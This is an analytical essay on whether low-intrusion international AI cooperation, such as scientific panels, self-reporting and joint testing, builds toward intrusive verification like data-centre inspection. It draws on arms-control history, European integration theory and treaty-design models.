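# Whether low-intrusion international AI functions build toward intrusive ones

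## What separates low-intrusion from intrusive functions, and what would it mean for one to build toward the other?

Governments cooperate on artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through low-intrusion functions, which are international tasks that need no outside access to a state's sites, systems or secrets. Their scientists write joint assessments, their officials exchange information voluntarily, and their technical institutes compare ways of testing AI models. An intrusive function gives outsiders access that the state could otherwise refuse. The standard example is on-site inspection. Most intrusive functions serve verification, meaning checks by outsiders that a state is doing what it agreed to do.

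Some diplomats hope that low-intrusion functions will lead to intrusive ones. On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that governments should use two new UN bodies, a scientific panel and a governance dialogue, to agree on common methods for evaluating and verifying AI risks. He said they should then work toward a framework with independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He wants that framework within a year and suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

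### A ladder of access

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) ranks ways of monitoring states by how intrusive they are, from self-reporting up to the inspection of large data centres. This ranking can be extended to six levels, with scientific assessment at the bottom, joint testing in the middle, and inspection split into a milder and a harsher form. The levels differ in how much an outsider gets to see.

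Scientific assessment needs no access, because experts work from published research. The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers for one recent assessment. Government representatives review key documents line by line before approving them, but they do so without giving access to anything of their own. The AI counterpart is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It presented a preliminary report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, with a warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

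With self-reporting, a state describes its own conduct and nobody visits to check. Governments report on their climate policies this way under the Paris Agreement. For AI, Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reported that the United States would propose an incident warning system with China, which would presumably depend on what each government chose to disclose. The Biological Weapons Convention, which relies on voluntary exchanges of information, shows the weakness of this method. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of the convention until defectors exposed it.

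Peer review brings in outside examiners, who look at a state's laws and sometimes at how well officials enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, and the International Civil Aviation Organization both work this way. For AI, functions at this level have only been proposed. Ho and colleagues imagine an organisation that would certify countries for sound AI regulation. Other states might then restrict AI imports from uncertified countries, much as they close their airspace to flights from places that lack aviation certification.

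In joint testing, technical staff from several states apply the same methods to the same object and compare results. Seismologists did this from 1984, when they ran trial exchanges of station data to see how well they could detect underground nuclear explosions. A treaty banning such explosions opened for signature twelve years later. In AI, the work falls to the national safety institutes, which governments set up to measure risks from advanced models and share research on evaluating them. Joint testing can be low-intrusion or intrusive, depending on the access it requires. Testing a model that anyone can download exposes no secrets, but testing an unreleased model inside a company's own systems gives foreign staff access that the company and its government could have refused.

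Scheduled inspection of declared sites is clearly intrusive. The state lists its facilities, and inspectors visit to check the list against what they find. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out routine inspections of this sort. The AI equivalent would be visits to large registered data centres, which have only been proposed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places international proposals for governing computing power at the conceptual or early negotiating stage. These proposals also depend on tools, such as meters built into chips, that nobody can yet make reliable enough.

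In the most intrusive inspections, inspectors arrive at short notice at places the state never declared. START I, the treaty that cut American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons, allowed short-notice inspections of suspect activities, and the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for "challenge" inspections after an allegation. For AI, inspectors would search for a hidden data centre or an unreported training run. This could be harder than the nuclear equivalent because chips give off no radiation.

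The ladder ranks functions by how much access they require, not by how useful they are. A good scientific assessment may do more for safety than a badly designed inspection. Higher functions do tend to be more politically difficult, and Ho and colleagues expect agreement to be harder to reach the more intrusive the monitoring is. States can also move back down the ladder, as Russia did when it halted inspections under New START, the successor to START I, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February.

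### The nuclear agency that AI writers have in mind

Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and limit its military use. It is an autonomous organisation within the UN system, with 178 member states in 2024. Its safeguards use accounting, monitoring and inspection to check that no state diverts nuclear material to weapons. The standard arrangement for a state without nuclear weapons is a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in the country. A state may also choose to accept the Additional Protocol, based on a 1997 model text, which gives the agency more information and wider access. Findings go to a Board of Governors of 35 states, thirteen of them chosen for their advanced nuclear technology. Wasil and colleagues explain that the agency cannot punish anyone, but the Board can refer a breach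 to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The comparison with AI became prominent in spring 2023, when three founders of the AI company OpenAI proposed an IAEA for "superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability. Guterres soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that Maas and Villalobos catalogued seven types of institution that scholars had proposed for AI, and found that the IAEA was a recurring example of the type that enforces rules. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found that the agency was a common model and a common target of criticism. Critics object that software is harder to monitor than uranium and that private companies lead AI development. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential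 Opacity* (2026) adds that an inspector can measure nuclear material without matching the skill of the people who made it, whereas judging what an AI system can do takes expertise close to the developer's own.

These objections apply more to whether AI inspection would work than to how governments come to accept inspectors. The IAEA is an unusually useful example of the latter, because its members widened its access in the 1990s after the discovery of Iraq's hidden weapons programme.

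### Three views of what modest functions do

The incremental thesis is the claim that low-intrusion functions help to bring about intrusive ones later. Guterres's plan relies on it, as does *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the United Nations advisory body on AI. The advisory body proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a small office rather than an agency with powers of verification and enforcement. It thought that nobody had yet made the case for such an agency, and it saw little interest among governments in an expensive new organisation. But it added that governments might need something stronger if the risks became more serious. "There is precedent for such evolution," it wrote, and traced a path from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, through the Geneva Protocol of 1925, to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 with its inspectors.

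The substitution thesis is the claim that low-intrusion functions persist and take the place of intrusive ones. The same recommendations will worry someone who holds this view, because a government that can point to a panel, a dialogue and an office has an answer for voters who want action on AI, and may feel less pressure to accept anything more demanding. The Biological Weapons Convention looks like an example, since it opened for signature in 1972 and still has no formal process for inspection. But the thesis also requires that inspection would have come, or come sooner, without the more modest arrangement.

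The early functions may also make no difference. Governments may admit inspectors when they fear a rival's cheating more than they fear exposure, regardless of any earlier meetings. Wasil and colleagues lean toward this view, predicting that states will allow transparency over AI in proportion to the risks they perceive. Hatz reports a similar argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from stopping the spread of weapons.

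These views lead to quite different practical advice. A diplomat who wants AI inspection and believes the incremental thesis should build up the scientific panel now. One who believes the substitution thesis should be wary of any modest agreement that contains no commitment to go further. If early functions have no effect on later ones, governments should judge the early ones by their immediate usefulness and find another route to inspection. Which view is right may differ from field to field.

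### Four meanings of "build toward"

Much of the disagreement comes from the loose phrase "builds toward." In its weakest sense, it means only that one function comes before another, which a list of dates is enough to establish.

In a stronger sense, low-intrusion functions build toward intrusive ones if working together creates trust and that trust makes governments more willing to accept inspection. This idea has some support. In a study of nuclear safety cooperation that Hatz summarises, Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Yet trust can also reduce the demand for inspection. START I let each side station inspectors permanently at certain of the other's facilities. New START dropped that continuous presence at missile factories, and Wasil and colleagues suggest greater trust between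 the two countries as one possible reason, alongside cost. Anyone who argues from trust therefore has to explain why it would lead governments to accept more inspectors rather than fewer.

"Build toward" can also mean supplying trained staff, tested methods and legal texts that later negotiators can copy. The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988 for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the agency later organised inspections under START I. The designers of the OPCW modelled it on the IAEA. In both cases, though, the help came from a body that already carried out inspections. A scientific panel trains people to write assessments, which does little to prepare them to search a data centre. Joint testing is more likely to produce useful methods, since an inspector would need reliable ways to measure what a model can do.

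Finally, the early function may create an organisation that goes on to seek wider powers. Its staff see the gaps in what they know and have a professional interest in closing them. The United Nations advisers suggested that the scientific panel could commission research on the dangers that might justify a stronger agency. The panel, which would have no access itself, would then help make the case for a body that did. But only governments can grant such powers, and they may refuse.

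### Why sequence does not prove cause

Modest functions usually come first because governments find them easier to agree on. Years of reports and meetings will therefore tend to precede a regime with inspectors, even if they did nothing to bring it about.

The chemical weapons precedent shows how hard it is to tell whether an early agreement led to a more intrusive one. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for inspections, came sixty-eight years after the Geneva Protocol, and so long a gap makes a causal link harder to establish. The Protocol also banned bacteriological warfare, yet the later convention on biological weapons has no inspectors. The United Nations advisers offer a rival explanation, crediting the world wars with producing the modern international system and ever more powerful weapons with producing the regimes that limit them.

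No controlled experiment can test whether one function built toward another. Hatz relays warnings from scholars who draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Ord cautions that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe caution that a single case is a weak basis for a rule and that the historical record may be biased. Still, some evidence is stronger than the order of events alone, and four questions help to find it.

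1. Did the same body or the same members take the next step? If they did, the earlier function had at least a channel through which to exert influence. If a different group of states built an inspectorate from nothing, the earlier function can have contributed little beyond its example. A "yes" is only weak evidence, because governments may hand a new task to a familiar organisation for convenience.

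2. Did negotiators rely on the earlier stage? Signs of this include clauses copied from older agreements, technical trials that delegates cited, and drafters who had worked in the earlier body. This is the best test of whether staff, methods and legal templates carried over. It is less good at detecting trust, which leaves fewer traces on paper.

3. Was there a rival cause? A war, a scandal, a change of government or a new means of detection might explain the step equally well. Finding one does not rule out a contribution from earlier work, since a shock may supply the political will while existing institutions supply the means. In that case the thing to establish is what governments could have agreed, and how quickly, with the shock alone.

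4. What happened where the early stage was missing? If inspection arrived just as readily without it, the incremental thesis is in trouble. If inspection arrived more readily, the substitution thesis gains. The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946, is one such case. It would have gone almost directly to international control of dangerous nuclear activities, with no period of modest cooperation beforehand, and it failed. That fits the incremental thesis, but the Soviet Union also saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and might well have rejected it after a decade of joint reports.

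## Why would modest cooperation lead to inspection?

The incremental thesis comes from functionalism, the theory that cooperation on technical tasks gradually extends to politically harder ones. Its best-known early advocate was David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political scientist. He set out the idea in his 1943 pamphlet *A Working Peace System*, when many reformers hoped to end war by designing a world state or a federation of democracies.

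### Mitrany's argument for starting with tasks

Mitrany thought that these reformers had started in the wrong place. *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* (Rosenboim, 2013) describes his alternative as an international system guided by practical needs rather than ideology. Mitrany had spent the 1930s in the United States and admired the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public agency that could build dams and supply electricity in a river basin shared by several states without any change to their borders.

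Mitrany wanted governments to do something similar across national borders. They would give an international agency a specific job, and the job would determine the agency's powers and membership. Governments could do this without first settling the larger argument about sovereignty. As such agencies multiplied and people came to rely on them, frontiers would matter less, and public support would move toward the agencies that met people's needs. In *The Functional Approach to World Organization*, Mitrany (1948) complained that reformers who accepted gradual change at home insisted on "the perfect goal and winged results" abroad.

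Mitrany was vaguer about how the later steps would happen. Rosenboim notes that the pamphlet gave few practical details, and Theiler (2022), in *International functionalism and democracy*, points out that Mitrany made no provision for democracy inside his agencies. That omission matters more for an inspectorate than for a statistics office, because legislators will want to know who controls the foreign inspectors entering their country's laboratories. Mitrany also did not explain why a government willing to let an international agency manage a river would open its weapons plants to one.

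### Haas and three kinds of spillover

Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, tried to fill that gap by putting more politics into the theory. His book *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) is a case study of the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries had placed those industries under joint management. The scheme came from Jean Monnet, a French economic planner who wanted to end the antagonism between France and Germany. *Transformations in World Politics* (Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues, 2005) describes it as Monnet's second-best, indirect route to that goal. Any future war would need coal and steel, and both industries were in decline, so governments also had an economic reason to share the costs of adjustment.

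Haas's approach became known as neofunctionalism. Mitrany had relied on technical experts, but Haas let politics push the process "forward, backward, and around" as people redefined their interests (Hart, *Haas, Ernst B*). Neofunctionalism's central concept is spillover, meaning that cooperation on one task creates pressure to cooperate on another. *Neofunctionalism* (Niemann and Schmitter, 2009) divides spillover into three forms.

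Functional spillover happens when one task cannot succeed without another. A common market in coal and steel would have been of limited use if each country had kept its own transport policy, since the raw materials had to cross borders smoothly. Governments that wanted the market therefore came under pressure to cooperate on transport too.

Political spillover works through influential people in each country. Haas expected trade unions, business associations and political parties to notice the benefits of the Community, move some of their activity to the European level and press their governments for more integration. Leon Lindberg, the other leading neofunctionalist of the period, paid more attention to civil servants. Thousands of them met in European working groups, where he thought they would get used to solving problems together.

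Cultivated spillover is the work of international officials. The High Authority, which ran the Community, and later the European Commission brokered deals in which each government gave something up and gained something in a related field. The officials had their own interest in these deals because broader cooperation expanded their mandate.

Events at first seemed to support Haas. By 1958 the six members had added the European Economic Community and a joint atomic energy agency, Euratom. They later formed their customs union ahead of schedule. Haas even predicted a European political community within the twelve-year transition period the members had set.

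The European Coal and Steel Community is still an awkward precedent for AI inspection. Its officials held modest supranational powers from the beginning, so its growth is weak evidence of how a voluntary, low-intrusion scheme would develop. Spillover in Haas's original sense also mostly describes cooperation spreading from one field to another, such as from coal to transport, whereas moving from self-reporting to inspection deepens cooperation within a single field. Niemann later allowed for this by adding pressures "from within", which push governments to cooperate more closely on a task they already share.

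Such pressure depends on whether the modest task would fail without the intrusive one. Suppose governments agreed to limit the size of AI training runs and to report their own totals. Each would soon wonder whether the others' figures were accurate, and the limit might collapse unless someone checked them. A scientific panel creates much less pressure, because its members can summarise published research for decades without inspecting any sites. Lindberg similarly thought that spillover in Europe required a task that was inherently tied to others.

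### What governments learn about their partners

Many diplomats would give a simpler explanation, that starting small lets governments find out whom they can trust. If they are right, states with a long record of honest dealings should be the first to admit each other's inspectors.

The harder a clean record is for a cheat to produce, the more it reveals. In an example with invented numbers, a government starts out 60% confident that its partner is honest. Honest states file a clean report 95% of the time, because they occasionally make mistakes, and cheats do so 70% of the time. Honest states also pass an inspection 95% of the time, but cheats pass only 20% of the time.

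The government can update its belief with Bayes' rule. It starts with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, that the partner is honest. Each clean report multiplies those odds by about 1.36 (0.95/0.70), and each passed inspection by 4.75 (0.95/0.20).

| Clean results in a row | Belief after self-reports | Belief after inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 67% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 97% |
| 3 | 79% | 99% |

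One inspection is worth more than three reports in this example, and the government would need fourteen clean reports in a row to become 99% confident. Even fourteen is probably too few, because the calculation treats each report as an independent test, and a state that has fooled its partners once can use the same false accounts the next year.

Self-reporting does have some value. A bad report would cut the government's confidence that the other state is honest from 60% to 20%, because cheats file one six times as often as honest states do. Partners can also make reports more informative by checking them without entering the country, for instance against satellite images, which would make it harder for cheats to file a convincing report. Without some such check, governments learn little about each other's intentions from low-intrusion functions, and trust is more likely to come after inspection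 than before it.

Monitoring may arise from distrust rather than high trust. In *Neo-Neo-Functionalism*, Schmitter (2002) explains the European Union's supranational institutions partly by distrust among its members. They do not rely on one another to keep agreements, so they need an independent body to monitor them and sometimes enforce the rules. They are also wary of that body, so they divide its tasks among several institutions and restrict its freedom.

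This suggests a more modest role for trust. A government deciding whether to admit inspectors has to judge the inspectors as well as the rival state, and it will worry about leaks. An agency would offer some reassurance if it had handled confidential reports for years without a leak, but a panel that works from published papers has no such record.

### Experts, staff, lobbies and officials

Modest cooperation could still help in ways that have little to do with honesty. One is through shared technical knowledge, which Haas studied for much of his later career. He looked at what Ruggie had named "epistemic communities", professionals who agree on how a problem works and share political values, such as Keynesian economists. Haas thought they could change how governments saw their own interests, especially on highly technical subjects. But he accepted that expert agreement was irrelevant until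 governments took notice of it.

If shared knowledge leads to inspection, we should see governments move toward the experts' advice after the experts agree. The experts would also have to agree that the danger was serious, that self-reports could not reveal it, and that inspectors could. A scientific panel might easily agree on the first point and never on the other two. It might also agree that remote monitoring was good enough, and that agreement would weaken the case for sending inspectors.

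Trained staff and tested methods mainly shorten the delay once a government wants inspection; they do not make it want inspection. After a serious AI accident, negotiators who already had an agreed testing method could write it straight into a treaty, while those without one might argue about methods until political interest faded. The value of this capacity is hard to evaluate before a crisis, because an institute doing useful preparation for inspection can look much the same as one that is merely keeping busy.

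Domestic groups push harder for international cooperation when they stand to gain from it. Niemann and Schmitter describe a more recent account of European integration, by Alec Stone Sweet and Wayne Sandholtz, in which companies that trade across borders ask for common regulation because they prefer one set of rules to fifteen national ones. AI developers could support joint testing for the same reason, since a single accepted test would save them from repeating the work in every market. Inspection would appeal to them much less because it exposes their secrets. On this reasoning, companies should lobby for common standards and resist inspectors, unless passing an inspection gets them something valuable, such as entry to a large market. Niemann and Schmitter agree that early neofunctionalists underestimated national leaders and may have overestimated interest groups.

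International officials have a more consistent interest in expansion. If they drive the process, proposals for greater access should appear in a secretariat's papers before governments propose them. Organisations with permanent staff should also expand more than a series of summits whose host changes every year, since a summit leaves nobody to argue for the next step. Lindberg thought the Commission's central position was a great advantage because it let officials cultivate civil servants and interest groups inside every member state. A small office serving an annual dialogue has far fewer such contacts.

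### The legal version

International lawyers have their own forms of gradualism. The lightest is soft law, or written commitments that are not binding. Governments can adopt them quickly, often without asking their parliaments, and then see how they work. Supporters hope the wording will become familiar enough for negotiators to reuse it in a treaty.

A framework convention is binding from the start, but it sets only general duties and leaves specific ones to later protocols. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, contrast it with the usual piecemeal method, in which states write a treaty on one isolated problem and don't provide for later agreements. They find three kinds of clause in a typical framework convention. The first states the aims of the whole regime. The second commits the parties to broad, vaguely worded duties, such as taking "measures" or developing policies.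 The third creates permanent bodies, usually a regular conference of the parties and a secretariat, to oversee the treaty and negotiate the protocols. The standard example of success is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which led to the Montreal Protocol.

States can accept the first treaty because it requires little of them. Joining gives them a place to hold later talks, a staff that prepares proposals and an acknowledged duty to address the problem. Most protocols are open only to states that have joined the parent convention, so a government that wants a say in the stricter rules has a reason to join early. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Timothy Meyer, who argues that collective bodies of this kind limit a state's freedom to choose its negotiating partners issue by issue. This gives members some assurance that the others will include them in future talks.

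These advantages are mostly procedural. A conference that meets every year gives governments regular chances to agree on inspection, but any government can refuse a protocol as easily as it could have refused a separate treaty. The vague duties may also demand so little that a state can meet them with a strategy document. Villalobos and Maas warn that many framework conventions have proved ineffective and that one on AI could too.

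Their remedy is a hybrid treaty, which regulates in detail the matters on which states already agree and leaves the disputed ones for later. The Basel Convention, for example, set detailed rules for moving hazardous waste across borders and left liability for damage to a protocol. An AI treaty could likewise start with a specific requirement, such as incident reports in a common format, and leave inspection to a protocol. This would make the first stage more useful in itself, but it would bring inspection closer only if one of the mechanisms already described made governments want the protocol.

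### Haas's doubts and the replies

Haas initially thought spillover was more or less automatic, but he came to doubt that his mechanisms were reliable. The immediate cause was the "empty chair" crisis of 1965–66, when Charles de Gaulle, the French president, paralysed the European Community. One determined leader had halted both the gradual growth of the Commission's authority and a planned move to majority voting. In the 1970s Haas twice declared in print that his theory was becoming obsolete.

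His research outside Europe was just as discouraging. In a 1961 article, *International Integration*, he asked whether techniques developed in Brussels and Luxembourg could work in Accra, Bangkok or Cairo, or at the United Nations. He concluded that other regions would follow their own impulses. He then coded more than forty years of conventions from the International Labour Organization, a global body that sets employment standards, and found few of the effects he had predicted. Ruggie and colleagues report that most of the cooperation he studied remained "encapsulated", meaning that it continued but didn't spread or teach governments much.

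Haas's explanation is a serious problem for the incremental thesis. He found that international tasks work best when they are separable from national power and status. That is why coal quotas and labour statistics make good starting points. Inspection of weapons or advanced AI, however, concerns what governments most want to protect. The separability that makes a modest function easy to begin may therefore prevent it from leading to an intrusive one.

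Europe then began to integrate again. In the mid-1980s its governments signed the Single European Act, a treaty to complete the common market, and they later adopted a single currency, which they had rejected several times as too great an intrusion on sovereignty. Ruggie and colleagues cite the scholar Emanuel Adler's judgment that Haas had been "wrong about being wrong." The common market also produced a clear case of functional spillover. Once governments planned to remove border checks between members, they needed shared rules on visas, asylum and external borders, because one country's lax controls would have undermined everyone else's.

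Philippe Schmitter, a former student of Haas, kept the theory but dropped the claim that spillover is automatic. In his version, governments under pressure have several options. They can "spill around" by creating more specialised bodies that they control themselves, "muddle about" by cooperating without changing the institutions, or "spill back" by withdrawing from commitments. They can also "build up" by giving an existing organisation more authority over the subjects it already covers. Of these options, build-up is closest to what advocates of AI inspection want.

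In Niemann's revision of neofunctionalism, functional pressure works only if the people in charge find it compelling, which is more likely when they care a great deal about the original goal and when that goal clearly depends on the next step. Attachment to sovereignty and domestic opposition work against integration. Critics such as Andrew Moravcsik complained that revisions of this kind had left neofunctionalism too indeterminate to guide research. The complaint is partly justified, since a theory that allows for advance, stagnation and retreat is hard to refute. Schmitter answers that any adequate theory of integration must also explain why states refuse to cooperate or later defect. Haas was eventually persuaded, and in an introduction he finished weeks before his death in 2003, he judged the revised tradition "no longer obsolescent."

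The revised theory is more believable than the original, but it gives less reason to expect cooperation to deepen. Schmitter lists circumstances that made Western Europe unusually favourable to integration: its states were all democracies, their citizens could organise across borders, and another organisation handled external security. Members also trusted one another not to use force, so they worried less about who gained more. The United States and the Soviet Union had almost none of these advantages, yet they let each other inspect their missile sites. Inspection evidently does not require European conditions, though reaching it gradually might.

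## Why might modest cooperation become a permanent substitute?

The labour conventions that Haas studied lasted for decades without leading to anything more intrusive. That alone does not support the substitution thesis, which requires that the easier arrangement hindered a stronger one. Some of the best-known arguments for pessimism show only that modest cooperation cannot produce inspection.

### Promises that cost little to keep

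By the early 1990s several scholars, among them Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young, had noticed that governments kept most of the treaties they signed, even though they rarely punished one another for breaches. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, a lack of money or skill, and events that governments could not control. They thought the remedy was better ways of settling disputes, practical help and more openness. If they were right, governments could move on to harder commitments using the same cooperative approach.

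Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance has been high but think these scholars drew the wrong lesson from it. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than before, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. Both sets of orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. Governments can likewise choose treaties that are easy to comply with, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

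A compliance rate therefore means little without a measure of difficulty. Downs and his co-authors measure it by "depth", which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries would charge each other tariffs of 100% without a treaty. If one cheats on an agreed cut, it gains for one period, and then the other stops cooperating for a while. Cheating is unattractive only if the gain is smaller than the benefits lost during that punishment.

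They assume that a benefit in the next period is worth 95% of the same benefit now. A cheat then loses about 1.85 times the treaty's benefit per period if punished for two periods (0.95 + 0.95²), and 19 times that benefit if punished permanently (0.95/0.05). Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5% tariff cut. But as the cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits, and even permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

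Arms control before the late 1980s looks shallow by this measure. The American–Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based missiles when the United States was building none. The next agreement, SALT II, allowed the two arsenals to grow by 50–70%. Even the Montreal Protocol, the usual example of a successful framework convention, may have been less demanding than it seems. Downs and colleagues cite work by Murdoch and Sandler, who concluded that the protocol codified cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals that polluters were already willing to make.

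Later missile treaties required much more of their parties. START I cut the warheads it covered by about 40%, with little provision for punishing violations. Downs and his co-authors admit that such treaties exist, but they doubt that START I is a fair test, since the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its forces anyway.

The argument implies that nobody needs inspectors to check a promise that no one would gain by breaking. Ten years of faithful reporting under an undemanding scheme would be weak evidence that the members could manage a demanding one. Similarly, a run of clean self-reports is weak evidence that a state is honest. But the argument doesn't show that the undemanding scheme prevents a demanding one from following.

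One of the paper's own examples gives some support to the opposing view, that modest cooperation leads to deeper cooperation. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once in the agreement's history. In the 1990s the same governments negotiated much deeper trade rules and created the World Trade Organization to enforce them. Its rulings took effect unless every member rejected them, and retaliation became automatic if the offender neither changed its policy nor paid compensation. Downs and his co-authors believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper rules without the stronger enforcement. That is probably true, but those governments had also spent almost half a century cooperating under the weaker system. The history doesn't show how much of the change came from that experience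 and how much came from wanting freer trade.

### When reluctant states set the pace

A shallow agreement could still deepen once its members wanted more, but reluctant members may slow the process. Suppose 31 states belong to a treaty, each with its own preferred level of commitment, and changing the level takes a two-thirds majority, or 21 votes.

The states can be ranked from least to most willing. If the treaty is already at the level the 11th state prefers, only 20 states want it higher, one short of the 21 votes needed to change it. If it is at the level the 21st state prefers, only 20 want it lower. Any level between those two is therefore stable, and where the treaty settles within that range depends on where it began.

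Now suppose that every state gradually comes to want more, perhaps because the danger has become clearer. The stable range moves up, but the treaty stays the same while it is still within that range. Eventually the treaty lies at the range's lower edge, which is exactly the level the 11th state wants. From then on, the treaty can rise only as fast as the level that reluctant state wants.

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) describes a strategy that could help. A small group of the most willing states agrees on a deep commitment and admits other states later, in order of their willingness. Because the treaty starts deep, the two-thirds rule that made a shallow treaty hard to deepen protects this one from being weakened.

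A made-up example shows how much difference this could make. The least willing of the 31 states wants a level of 1, the next wants 2, and so on up to 31, and every state wants one point more each year. If all 31 states join at once, they settle on 16, the level the middle state wants. If the eleven most willing states begin alone, they start at 26.

| Year | 11th state wants | Middle state wants | Level if all join at once | Level if the willing start |
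|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 16 | 16 | 26 |
| 5 | 16 | 21 | 16 | 26 |
| 10 | 21 | 26 | 21 | 26 |
| 15 | 26 | 31 | 26 | 26 |

By the fifth year the enthusiasts can admit everyone else without weakening the treaty, because only 20 of the 31 members would then vote for a level below 26. The two versions of the treaty now have the same members with the same preferences, but one is ten points deeper. This advantage ends in the fifteenth year, when both treaties are at 26 and the 11th state determines how fast both deepen. To stay ahead, the enthusiasts would have to keep some reluctant states out for longer.

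The example also assumes that latecomers would join a treaty deeper than they like rather than stay outside it. That is plausible when membership brings access to a large market, but less so when it mainly brings inspections.

Downs and his co-authors test their strategy on the history of the European Union and on twenty multilateral environmental agreements. In outline, the Union's history matches the strategy well. It grew from six founding members to fifteen by 1995, and cooperation among its members deepened over the same period. But de Gaulle vetoed Britain's application twice in the 1960s, so the order of entry depended partly on one man's objections. The twenty environmental agreements are a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides the order in which states joined.

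The strategy concerns membership and depth. Applying it to inspection extends the original argument by treating "depth" as the amount of access that states grant. Voting rules are a further difficulty, because many international bodies decide by consensus, which lets a single unwilling state stop any increase in access. Treaties can avoid this problem with an optional protocol, which reluctant members can stay out of without holding back the states that accept it.

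A state's decision to stay out matters a great deal in military affairs. Friendly states could start inspecting one another immediately, but the state whose conduct worries them would be outside the group. If the United States and its allies opened their data centres to each other, they would learn nothing about China's.

The voting argument only partly supports the claim that modest cooperation becomes a permanent substitute. Admitting reluctant states early and giving them a vote holds the treaty back, whatever its first task is. A modest arrangement among willing states would avoid this problem, but one open to every government might not if the same members had to approve any later increase in access.

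### Too much access for one side and too little for the other

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives a reason to doubt that governments refusing full inspection would accept a compromise partway up the ladder of access. Access that reassures one side can endanger the other, because an inspector looking for banned weapons may also learn where a country's other forces are, how strong they are and how best to attack them.

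Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. An agreement prevents secret arming when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right-hand side is the reward for cheating. λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new weapons than if the agreement collapsed, and k is the cost of the effort. The left-hand side is the punishment. S is the total benefit of the agreement to both sides, which is also the most that the watching state could offer as a reward for honesty and then withdraw. It withdraws the reward if the weapons appear or if it detects the effort first, which happens with probability τ. δ discounts the future.

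A deal requires τ, the chance of detecting cheating, to reach a minimum. The minimum is higher when a state could arm quickly or when the new weapons would greatly change the balance of power. If spies and satellites already detect cheating often enough, the two sides can make a deal without inspectors. If they don't, the state must open itself to inspection, and the inspections must not reveal so much that the watching state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement.

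Suppose one side needs a 70% chance of detecting a secret programme, but any system with more than a 50% chance would expose the other side to attack. No agreement can then meet both conditions. A compromise at 60% is the worst option, because it does not reassure the first side and still exposes the second to attack.

In the model, if inspection revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two sides could always find an acceptable deal, however hostile they were and however tempted to cheat. By this account, the obstacle to inspection is that governments keep other secrets in the same places. Years of friendly meetings may build trust, but they don't remove that obstacle.

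Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three periods of arms competition that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. One minister worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which relied on a British guarantee against Germany. But the great powers did limit their large warships, which took years to build and which spies could count in the shipyards.

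Iraq between 1991 and 2003 is the most tragic of the cases. Inspectors needed to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes. That office also protected him, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American intelligence officers had joined earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but still obstructed these visits, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

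The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on a successful compromise over inspections. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but later realised that it could not accept such visits to its own factories. In the second round, it proposed access to only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could perhaps have hidden some violations, but both governments judged that the system would reveal enough.

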